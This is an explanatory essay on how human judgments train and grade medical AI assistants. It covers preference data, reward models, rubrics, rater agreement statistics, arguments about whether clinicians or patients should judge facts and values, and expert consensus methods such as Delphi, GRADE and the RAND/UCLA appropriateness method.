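# Whose judgment should define a good answer from a medical AI assistant

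## How human judgments train and grade a medical AI assistant

A medical AI assistant is a large language model used to answer health questions. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Hospitals buy some of these assistants for their staff. Others are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that anyone can ask about a rash or a blood test. Training on text teaches a model to write fluently, but it does not reliably teach it which of two fluent replies would be better for a sick person. Developers therefore ask people to judge answers, train the model on those judgments, and use further judgments to test it. The judges may be doctors, paid workers with no clinical training, or users themselves. They often disagree, and there is no settled view on who should supply the judgments.

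OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT a health-related question, up from the 230 million reported that January in its *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A March poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. Some of these uses bear directly on care. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults use chatbots to help understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

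Conversation logs do not depend on what people remember. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that US adults had agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of the 28 subjects, and 49% of participants had at least one conversation that touched on it. The participants volunteered, so they may not match the wider public.

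### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a woman asks whether she can give ibuprofen to her father, who has a headache and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is warm and short, and says that one dose with food will be fine. Answer B advises against ibuprofen because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. It suggests paracetamol instead, and adds that a sudden severe headache, or one that follows a fall, needs emergency care. A rater reads both answers and picks the one they think is better. The question, the two answers and the rater's choice make one entry in the preference data, which is the record of these choices.

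Developers collect a large number of such entries and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how highly people would rate that answer. Raters never supply that number. They only choose, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

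P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap r_A − r_B is ln(p/(1 − p)). A 70% majority for A gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

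Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. When 70% of raters choose answer A and 30% choose B, a model that scores the two answers equally has an average penalty of 0.69 per choice. If it scores A higher by 0.85, the average falls to 0.61, the lowest possible for that split. At a gap of 2, the average rises to 0.73 because the model gives A too high a probability and incurs a large penalty for every rater who chose B. In practice, few pairs get a hundred raters. Developers more often gather one or a handful of choices on each of many pairs, and the reward model has to infer the likely split from similar cases.

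Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because an assistant trained only to maximize the score tends to produce text that the reward model overrates.

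In the warfarin example, answer A is the dangerous one. If 70% of raters picked it because they liked its tone, the formula puts A ahead by 0.85. The result would be the same if A were the safe answer and those raters had chosen it for its safety, because the formula uses only how often raters chose A, not why or how strongly they preferred it. A pharmacist who rejects A because it could cause a bleed counts as much as someone who found B a little long, so the pooled result behaves much like a vote. Later steps can't recover the raters' reasons, because the reward model learns only from their choices and whatever patterns in the text happen to go with them.

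Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the assistant is to write that answer than it was before this training began. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The procedure is simpler, but it uses the same information, which doesn't include the reasons for each preference.

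In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), Wang, Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a small open model to write clinic notes from doctor-patient conversations. The model first learned to imitate notes by Gemini Pro, a larger Google model. The team then sampled the small model's own notes on 147 conversations, collected human preferences between them, and ran two rounds of DPO on those preferences. In a final blinded test on 40 other conversations, three physicians rated notes by the small model, by Gemini Pro and by doctors. They found the small model's notes acceptable or better on accuracy, completeness and readiness for use in 90.4% of individual evaluations, though Gemini Pro scored highest on all three. It is less clear how much the human preferences contributed, because the evidence is mostly the impression of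 two out of three physician reviewers, who saw fewer invented details after the first round.

### Rubrics and grader models

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, that sets out the reasons for a grade before anyone looks at an answer. For the warfarin question, a physician might give 8 points for explaining that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, 4 for naming a safer painkiller and 6 for saying when a headache needs emergency care. The physician might also take away 10 points for recommending ibuprofen. Answer B earns all 18 available points, while Answer A earns none and loses 10.

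The number of points given to each item is also a judgment. A third answer that warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol but leaves out the emergency advice gets 12 of 18 points, or 67%. If the physician had thought the emergency advice worth only 2 points, the same answer would have scored 12 of 14, or 86%. The facts about warfarin are the same in both cases. The scores differ only because the physician gave the emergency advice a different weight, and the percentage doesn't show that judgment.

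Physicians sometimes apply a rubric by hand, but this is slow and expensive, so developers use a grader model for the repetitive work. The developer gives a language model the question, the answer and a criterion, asks whether the answer meets the criterion, and adds up the points. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, also describes grader models that compare two answers head to head, check an answer against a reference text, or attach a safety label. Some can consult guidelines or drug references while grading. This matters for a question like the one about warfarin, where a grader model relying on false information about the drug would award points for the wrong advice.

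Grader models have faults that a physician reading the same answers might not have. They may give higher scores to whichever answer comes first, to longer answers, to fluent text with weak reasoning, or to the output of related models. Researchers can shuffle the order, hide which system wrote an answer, control for length and repeat the grading, all remedies that Li and colleagues list. None of these helps if the grader makes the same medical error as the model it grades. The review found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many of the studies that checked, but agreement varied widely between tasks. A good result on clinic notes is therefore weak grounds for trusting the same grader on advice about drug doses.

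More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have contributed to OpenAI's programme, and they have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). They note where a response misses context, sounds too confident or should send someone to a doctor, and their comments become rubrics. This kind of work also produced HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations with physician-written criteria.

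Rubrics began in this field mainly as tests, but developers now also use rubric scores as training rewards. The assistant writes several answers to a practice question, a grader model scores each against the rubric, and training favours the answers with more points. The rubric and grader model together take the place of the reward model described above. Gaps in the criteria do more harm in training than in a test, where they only leave faults unmeasured, because the assistant gets no reward for including what the rubric omits. In its announcements, OpenAI describes rubrics as a way to measure progress and mentions "dedicated training" for health, but doesn't say what that training rewards.

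### Measuring whether raters agree

Both routes depend on raters whose judgments another competent person would roughly repeat. The plainest check is to give two people the same answers and count how often they match, but raw agreement flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

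A chance-corrected agreement score equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In an invented example, two clinicians each read the same 100 answers and mark whether each one says when to seek emergency care.

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

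They agree on 80 answers, the 70 that both marked as met and the 10 that both marked as not met. But each rater says "met" 80% of the time. Two people who did that at random would both say "met" on 64% of answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not met" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had said "met" half the time and they still agreed on 80 answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

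Correcting for chance makes a similar difference in real data. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify rubric criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative criteria call for a value judgment. The models agreed 80% of the time, compared with the 65% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.43, which is moderate on a common scale.

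Because kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are, some researchers prefer other statistics. Wang and colleagues reported values of 0.80 to 0.83 for their physicians on Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided ratings. These values are not directly comparable to a kappa of 0.43, so they don't show that the physicians agreed twice as well. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the raters are right. Two raters who both wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will agree perfectly, and kappa will not detect the error. Detecting it requires verification, which means establishing whether a medical claim is true, as opposed to finding it convincing.

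### Writing criteria, applying them and receiving the answer

When a developer reports that physicians judged its assistant's answers, the physicians may have decided what counts as a good answer, or they may have decided whether particular answers qualified. A model can also do the second job. The person who receives the answer may have had no part in either.

With preference data, the rater usually both sets the standard and applies it. Even with general instructions, each rater brings their own standards to the comparison, and the data record only which answer they chose. A rubric separates these jobs. A physician writes the criteria, and a grader model can then apply them thousands of times without the physician seeing any of the results. Criteria written with clinical expertise are therefore not necessarily applied with it. In other cases, skilled clinicians have to apply a criterion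 that they would never have written.

Wang and colleagues had a panel of internal medicine physicians set a standard format for the notes before training, because the existing reference notes varied so much in style and quality. Physicians later rated the results. The panel at least shared a profession with the clinicians who would read such notes. The patients whose visits the notes describe took no part in setting the format or rating the results.

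With a public chatbot, the judges are further removed from the people who receive the answers. In one test that OpenAI describes, physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated the model GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion. One criterion was accuracy, which physicians are well placed to judge. Another was how helpful the answer was for a health decision, which required the panel to estimate what would help somebody else decide. That person might weigh a small risk of serious harm quite differently from a doctor.

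The person who reads the answer may not be the patient either. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans were sending ChatGPT over 40 million messages a week about another person's care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. In the warfarin example, the daughter reads the reply and can say whether she understood it, but her father takes the tablet and bears the risk of bleeding.

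## What makes a medical answer good, and who can judge each part

Nearly everyone who knows that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in someone on warfarin would choose another painkiller. Other health questions remain unsettled even when people know the facts. For example, a 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart and clot. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. A blood thinner would make a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely. She is afraid of bleeding and asks an AI assistant whether she should take the drug.

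The assistant could give any of three replies. Reply A recommends the drug because, at her age, the protection against stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding. Reply B advises against it because bleeding frightens her so much. Reply C explains how much the drug would change each risk and asks her what she fears most before recommending anything.

Some invented figures show how A and B could rest on the same facts. Suppose that of 100 people like her, 10 would have a stroke over five years without the drug and 4 with it, while 3 would have a serious bleed without it and 7 with it. The drug prevents 6 strokes and causes 4 bleeds. If she thinks a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, she should take it. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the 4 bleeds count as much as 8 strokes, and she is better off without the drug. The two options are equally good if a bleed is 1.5 times as bad for her as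 a stroke, but no trial can determine whether it is. A choice like this, between medically acceptable options that patients may value differently, is a preference-sensitive decision.

### Four parts of a good answer

A rater who prefers one of these replies may be judging its facts, its advice, its wording or its regard for what this woman cares about. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. Exposing a mistake also takes different evidence for each part, and different people tend to see that evidence.

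A reply is factually correct if its claims are true. If Reply C says that the drug prevents six strokes per hundred people and good trials find two, the reply is wrong, however reassuring she finds it. Someone who knows the trials, or can find and read them, can spot the error. The woman mostly can't, and she won't learn of it from her own outcome, because if she takes the drug and has no stroke, she can't tell whether she would have had one without it. The philosopher Daniel Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, calls a disagreement "medically assessable" when studies or medical reasoning could in principle settle it. This includes questions that nobody has studied. Raw vegetables may never have been tested as a cure for gangrene, but what doctors know about vegetables and the human body is enough to reject the idea.

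Appropriateness is the degree to which the expected health benefit of an action exceeds its expected harm. Advice to take the drug would be inappropriate if people like her bled much more often than the adviser assumed. Doctors who treat the condition are most likely to notice this mistake, because they know which details matter, such as an earlier stomach bleed. But weighing the benefit against the harm also requires deciding how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. A clinician who calls the drug appropriate has used some such ratio, probably without stating it, and a ratio that suits most patients may not suit her.

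A reply fits the woman's values if it helps her towards the choice she would make once she understood the outcomes. It is a sign of a mistake if she rejects the advice when she learns more, or regrets it for some reason other than bad luck. She is the person placed to notice, though perhaps only months later, and her doctor may never hear of it. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, in *Patients’ preferences matter*, use the term "the silent misdiagnosis" for cases where doctors misjudge what patients want, and say doctors rarely find out. They also report that patients make different choices when they are well informed, which is a problem for Reply B because it includes no question about why she is afraid. She might believe that half the people on the drug bleed badly, or she might know the real figures and still dread a bleed more than a stroke. Her fear shows how she weighs the two outcomes only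 in the second case.

A reply communicates well if the person who asked comes away with a correct understanding that she can use. One test is to have her explain the choice in her own words. If she thinks a drug makes a stroke impossible when it only lowers the risk, the reply failed, even if every sentence in it was true. Spotting the misunderstanding takes two people, because only she can say what she understood and someone else has to know whether it is right. Her feeling that the reply was clear is weaker evidence than her explanation.

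Numbers make the problem worse. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, writes that medical publications commonly report benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute ones. With the invented figures, a reply in that style would list 60% fewer strokes and 4 more bleeds per hundred people. Listing 6 fewer strokes per hundred people and 133% more bleeds would be equally accurate.

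### The case for dividing the work

If different people are placed to catch different mistakes, it seems natural to share out the judging. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a medical claim is true is a question for people with the relevant expertise.
2. How much each outcome matters is a question for the person who will live with it.
3. An answer to a health question usually contains judgments of both kinds.
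4. So no single group should judge the whole answer.

Much of this goes back to the ethicist Robert Veatch. His *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972) describes a doctor counselling a pregnant woman who had taken thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby, and adds that "speaking-as-a-physician that is a risk you shouldn't take". Medical training supports the statement about the odds, but Veatch asked what in that training lets the doctor say the rest as a physician, and not as a friend or a priest. He called the error "generalization of expertise", which means carrying authority on technical matters over into moral advice. Reply A takes the same step when it goes from the size of two risks to the claim that one outweighs the other.

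Veatch favored a kind of contract in which the patient's values set the framework and the doctor makes the many small decisions within it without asking about each one. He rejected what he called the engineering model, in which the doctor presents the facts and says nothing more. He thought this was wrong, and also impossible, because a doctor has to decide which facts are significant before presenting any.

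In later work Veatch went further and argued that doctors can hardly ever claim to know what is best for a patient. Groll objects that this confuses having no special expertise about values with not knowing what is good for people. He gives the example of Mr. Johnson, a competent man who would rather die than have his gangrenous toe amputated. His doctor can be confident that this is a bad decision, but knows it only as any sensible person might, and no study could support the opinion. On this view, a clinician rater's opinion about the woman's priorities may well be right, but a medical degree gives it no extra weight. Her right to decide also doesn't depend on her being right, and Groll accepts that competent patients may make bad decisions about their own care.

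Groll also shows where doctors' authority is strongest. When doctor and patient want the same result and disagree only about how to get it, the doctor can often claim to know best. The warfarin question was like that, since father, daughter and pharmacist all wanted the headache gone without a bleed. But people can use the same word for different goals. Two raters may both want the "safest" reply for the 72-year-old, one meaning the fewest strokes and the other the fewest bleeds. Their disagreement about what to avoid will then look like a disagreement about medicine.

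### Four ways to treat a patient's values

A rater who accepts that the values are the woman's still has to decide whether a good reply should take them as given, help her work them out or try to change them. Emanuel and Emanuel set out the main possibilities as ideal types in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992). The last column of the table applies them to the blood thinner.

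| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor does | Likely reply to the 72-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Selects information that encourages consent to the best treatment | Reply A, with little about bleeding |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Gives the relevant facts and carries out the patient's choice | The figures for both risks and no advice |
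| Interpretive | Unclear, and sometimes in conflict | Helps the patient work out what they want | Reply C, then a suggestion that fits her answer |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the health-related values that seem most worthy, without coercion | Reply C, then a case for giving one risk more weight |

The informative model is the purest form of the division of labour, and Emanuel and Emanuel reject it as an ideal because it presupposes that people already know what they want. Their example is a woman of 65 who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia came back. When it does, a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, she is torn, and more facts about chemotherapy won't resolve that. People can also reflect on their wishes and revise them, which Emanuel and Emanuel consider a large part of autonomy.

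They favour the deliberative model, in which the doctor recommends and tries to persuade, but they concede that it has serious problems. Doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health should rank against other goods, and the advice a patient gets would depend on which doctor she saw. Persuasion can also become paternalistic. The interpretive model can too, because a doctor short of time may impose their own values while claiming to voice the patient's. Reply B runs a similar risk, since it presents a recommendation as if it were simply what she wanted.

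These models were designed for doctors and patients who can meet more than once. Emanuel and Emanuel allow that the informative model may be justified at a walk-in centre, where doctor and patient meet once and have no time to explore the patient's values. A single exchange with a chatbot resembles that visit, but an assistant that remembers months of conversation has more information about the user. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) adapts the models to search engines, using the roles of customer servant, librarian, journalist and teacher.

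Patients who dislike one doctor's attitude to bleeding can find another doctor, but an AI assistant may apply the same trained attitude to everyone who asks it. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this concern about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. McDougall argued that value judgments fixed in such a system and hidden from its users put shared decision making at risk, but also thought that these systems could support it.

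Raters with different models of the assistant's role will grade the same reply differently. Someone who thinks an assistant should only inform will mark Reply A down for recommending anything, while someone who expects advice, as from a good doctor, will find a bare list of figures evasive. Neither has found a medical error, but in preference data their disagreement would look the same as one about the drug.

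### Where facts and values mix

The premise about expertise needs some care even for plain facts, because the expertise has to match the claim. Brown cites research in which 28% to 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple number questions wrong, such as converting a percentage to a number out of 1,000. Many also misjudge how likely it is that a person with a positive screening test has the disease. Doctors are still better placed than most patients to check medical claims, but a statistician might catch an error in Reply C's figures that a heart specialist would miss.

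Some judgments, such as deciding which risks to mention, are both factual and evaluative. Brown recounts the British case of Mrs Montgomery, whose obstetrician didn't tell her about the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. The doctor openly said she hadn't mentioned it because Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in her interest. The complication occurred, and the baby was left with cerebral palsy. A fact-checker could have approved everything the doctor said, because the value judgment was in what she left out. Mentioning every risk wouldn't solve the problem, since a patient can't pick out the important risk among many trivial ones.

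Deciding how much evidence is enough raises the same problem. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be whenever it could do harm outside science. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, loosening the threshold for statistical significance makes it less likely that a real danger is missed but makes a false alarm more likely, and tightening it does the reverse. A better experiment can reduce both errors.

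A single sentence in a medical reply can involve the same trade. Suppose the woman takes a herbal supplement, and the assistant must either tell her that it is safe with the blood thinner or tell her to avoid it. Let p be the probability that it is safe, F the harm of calling it safe when it isn't, and M the harm of warning her off it needlessly. Calling it safe has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and warning her has an expected harm of pM. Calling it safe is the better choice only when

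p > F / (F + M)

If false reassurance is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold is 0.9. But if the supplement relieves pain that nothing else has helped, a needless warning does her more harm. False reassurance might then be only three times as bad, and the threshold drops to 0.75. At a probability of 0.8, two experts who agree completely about the evidence could give her opposite advice because they weigh these harms differently.

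Some philosophers dispute that this brings values into science. Richard Jeffrey replied in the 1950s that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to others. Isaac Levi separated decisions about what to believe from decisions about how to act. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute either objection. On Jeffrey's view, the assistant would report the 0.8 and let the woman set her own threshold. That is often good practice and close to what Reply C does, but it doesn't remove the problem. Somebody decided which studies were sound enough to produce the 0.8, and Douglas points out that researchers take such risks when they choose methods and sort data, where the people who later use the result can't see them.

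Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend value-free science more broadly. They argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appeal to social values, and that bringing those values in would make agreement harder because there is no common standard for settling disputes about them. But they also distinguish the evidence needed to accept a scientific claim from the evidence needed to act. Advice about a supplement is advice about how to act, so their argument could succeed for science and still leave values in the judging of medical replies.

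Clinicians' values may also influence what they take the facts to be. Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth (2018), in *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, hypothesise that this can happen without anyone noticing. *Right to recommend, wrong to require*, a survey about requiring patients to stop smoking before surgery, offers some support. Physicians whose values influenced their answers emphasised the risk of complications more than value-neutral physicians did. The paper suggests that the first group probably overstated the risk, which is plausible, but a difference between two groups doesn't by itself show which one was wrong.

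All this counts against a strict split in which clinicians check only the facts and patients check only the values. Sorting the criteria that way would be hard in any case, as the moderate agreement between Borgohain and Mariathas's three language models suggests. The same points strengthen the conclusion that no single group should judge the whole answer. If doctors' values enter through omissions and thresholds, a panel of doctors who all feel the same way about bleeding is unlikely to notice, but a patient might notice and ask why the reply never mentioned nosebleeds. It would be sensible for both groups to judge the mixed items, and for clinicians to state the trade-offs they assumed. Kelly, Heath and colleagues (2015) ask for something similar in *The importance of values in evidence-based medicine*, where they say that medicine should make its values explicit, starting with the choice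 of which treatments to study.

### When the result falls on others

There are also limits to leaving value judgments to the person who lives with the result. In an emergency, doctors may have to act before anyone can ask what the patient wants. *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* argues that the profession can't avoid some value judgments, such as whether a tiny chance of success is worth pursuing for a patient who can't take part in the decision and left no instructions. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* limits this authority. There is wide agreement that physicians' views about medical harms and benefits may count, but not their views about whether a patient's choices are right or wrong. Its example is a report that a woman in Tennessee was denied prenatal care because she was unmarried. By the same standard, a clinician rater could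 mark down a reply for understating a serious harm, but not for helping someone whose way of life the rater dislikes.

Other requests affect people who will never see the reply. Suppose a man with a cold asks how to get antibiotics. They don't work against viruses, and unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes other people's infections harder to treat. If he thinks antibiotics will cure his cold, correcting him may be enough. The case is harder if he has a mild bacterial infection that would clear up anyway, but antibiotics would spare him a day of symptoms. His preferences can't be the only ones that count, because much of the harm would fall on strangers.

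Supporters of the division of labour can accept this. Groll reports that Veatch himself held that duties to others sometimes override a patient's interest, and Emanuel and Emanuel note that doctors urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex for other people's sake. Taken literally, the premise already covers the strangers, because they live with the result too. But that doesn't entitle the doctor to decide for them. Microbiologists can estimate how much resistance a course of antibiotics adds, but the public, or some body that can fairly represent it, should decide how many extra days of one man's sore throat are worth accepting to avoid that resistance.

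### Dividing the judging in practice

An early evaluation of a medical model divided the judging in nearly this way. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), physicians compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 to 1,066 consumer health questions with answers written by other physicians. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. Lay raters separately judged whether answers to a smaller set of questions were relevant and helpful, so they didn't have to verify medical claims, which lay people often can't do.

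Some of the nine points that physicians judged clearly called for expertise, such as which answer better reflected medical consensus. Others called for it only in part, such as which answer left out more important information and which could cause more severe harm. For the blood thinner, that would mean deciding whether failing to mention bleeding is worse than failing to mention stroke. None of the points covered whether an answer suited what the person cared about. The lay raters couldn't judge that either, because they were six people in India rating answers to other people's questions.

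Singhal and colleagues recognised that the better response is sometimes to ask for more information, but they tested single answers rather than conversations. A rater in such a test would see Reply C ask the woman its question, but not what the assistant did with her answer.

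## How medicine turns expert opinion into a standard

Trials settle some of doctors' disagreements about treatments, but a trial usually enrols a narrow range of patients, and doctors still have to advise the people it left out. Medical organisations often ask a group of experts to recommend what to do when trial evidence is lacking. Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, reviewed 177 articles on group judgment and described several predictable problems with ordinary committees. Only one person can speak at a time, high-status members sway the rest, and people sometimes go along with a view they think is wrong. A formal consensus method is meant to limit these problems by using a fixed procedure to collect experts' judgments, feed them back to the group and combine them.

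### Questionnaires, meetings and hearings

In the Delphi method, the experts never meet. RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s to forecast new technologies. An organiser sends each expert a questionnaire, collects the answers, and sends back a summary of the group's answers along with that expert's own. Everyone then answers again and can change their mind without embarrassment. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, drew on 12 reviews covering 883 Delphi studies and found that two or three rounds of questions were typical.

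Organisers often decide in advance what will count as consensus. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, give a rule used in recent projects to develop guidelines for reporting health research. An item goes into the guideline if at least 70% of participants rate it 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3.

The nominal group technique brings the experts together but restricts how they talk. Each person first writes down ideas alone. A facilitator then collects one idea at a time from each person until nobody has any left, and the group discusses each idea in turn. At the end the members vote or rate in private, and the organiser combines the results. Writing first makes it harder for the group to seize on the first suggestion, which matters if the head of the department speaks first.

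Consensus conferences, which the US National Institutes of Health began holding in 1977, resemble a jury trial. About ten panel members heard experts and interest groups in public, took comments from the audience, and then withdrew to write a statement they could all accept. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, criticise the closed-door deliberation and the risk that dominant members steer it. They add that the pressure to agree often left only the "lowest common denominator". For example, panel members might all agree that doctors should consider blood thinners for suitable patients, but that statement wouldn't help a woman who wants to know whether she is suitable.

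### Guideline panels and GRADE

Many guideline panels now use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations that an international working group has developed since 2000. It separates a panel's certainty about a treatment's effects from its judgment about whether people should have the treatment.

The panel first rates the certainty of the evidence on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, include too few people or cover the wrong kind of patient, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when an effect is very large.

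The panel uses an Evidence-to-Decision framework to turn the evidence into a recommendation. The framework is a table of questions about the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how much patients value each outcome, cost, fairness, and whether the treatment is acceptable and practical. Beside each question, the panel writes its judgment and the reasons for it, so a reader who disagrees with the recommendation can look for the specific judgment they dispute.

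The final recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means the panel thinks almost all informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one, which some guidelines call weak, means most would want it but many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. In the invented figures for the 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation, the blood thinner was worth taking unless she considered a bleed more than 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. If nearly all patients would put the ratio below 1.5, a panel can recommend the drug strongly. If a third would put it higher, the recommendation should be conditional, even if the figures are certain.

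Murphy and colleagues noted in 1998 that consensus groups seldom considered information about values explicitly. One interpretation they offered was that professionals know what their patients want and take it into account without saying so. The GRADE framework requires a panel to write that assumption down, although members can still guess what patients want. GRADE doesn't specify how members should reach agreement, so panels may discuss until they agree, vote or run a Delphi survey.

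### The RAND/UCLA method, step by step

Of these methods, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method most resembles an AI rating task, because its experts score hundreds of specific cases instead of drafting general advice. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure how often patients had procedures they didn't need, and later extended it to procedures that patients needed but didn't get. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how to run a panel.

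The work begins with a literature review, so that all the experts start from the same evidence. Where no trials exist, the review includes weaker studies and labels them as weaker. Fitch and colleagues allow at least six months of effort for the review if nobody has done one before.

Clinicians and researchers write the scenarios by combining the features doctors consider when deciding on a procedure. One heart scenario describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Past lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. Each term needs a written definition, because doctors in different countries can mean different things by a "positive stress test".

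The organisers then recruit a panel of 7 to 15 people, traditionally nine. They ask medical societies for nominations, check for conflicts of interest, and avoid people known to be domineering or rigid.

Each expert rates every scenario from 1 to 9 at home, without knowing who else is on the panel. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the expert can't judge. This is a weakness, because the two cases need different advice. The experts must ignore cost and imagine an average patient seeing an average doctor in an average hospital.

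The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing how many members gave each rating to each scenario, with only their own rating marked. The moderator, who can see who gave which rating, steers discussion towards the scenarios that divided the panel. Some disagreements disappear when members discover that they had different patients in mind. A heart panel might realise, for example, that one scenario covers both people with a negative stress test and people with an inconclusive one, and rewrite it as two. Fitch and colleagues distinguish this "artifactual" disagreement from real clinical disagreement, which the moderator doesn't press the panel to resolve.

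After the discussion everyone rates the scenarios again in private, and the researchers classify each one:

| Final ratings | Classification |
|---|---|
| Median of 7 to 9, without disagreement | Appropriate |
| Median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement | Uncertain |
| Median of 1 to 3, without disagreement | Inappropriate |

A nine-member panel disagrees on a scenario when at least three members rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. If the researchers also want to find patients who aren't getting a procedure they need, the panel rates the appropriate scenarios again for necessity. A procedure is necessary only if it would be improper not to offer it, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the likely benefit isn't small.

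Researchers still use versions of the method. For *Assessment of the appropriateness of cardiovascular preventive medication in older people*, experts rated 450 scenarios on starting and stopping drugs such as blood pressure tablets. *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data* describes a panel that used the method to choose measures of wasteful care. NOHARM, an AI safety benchmark, also uses the scale, with physicians rating medical actions from 1 to 9.

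### One set of ratings, two classifications

Suppose nine experts rate an operation for one kind of patient 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is the fifth rating, 7, which on its own would make the operation appropriate. But three experts rated it 1 to 3 and six rated it 7 to 9, so the panel disagrees and the researchers classify the scenario as uncertain. The mean would hide this split because it is 6, a rating no expert gave.

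If the expert who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two low ratings would remain and the operation would be classified as appropriate. The classification also depends on how the researchers define disagreement. A strict early definition required at least one 1 and at least one 9, and these ratings didn't include both, so they wouldn't have counted as disagreement.

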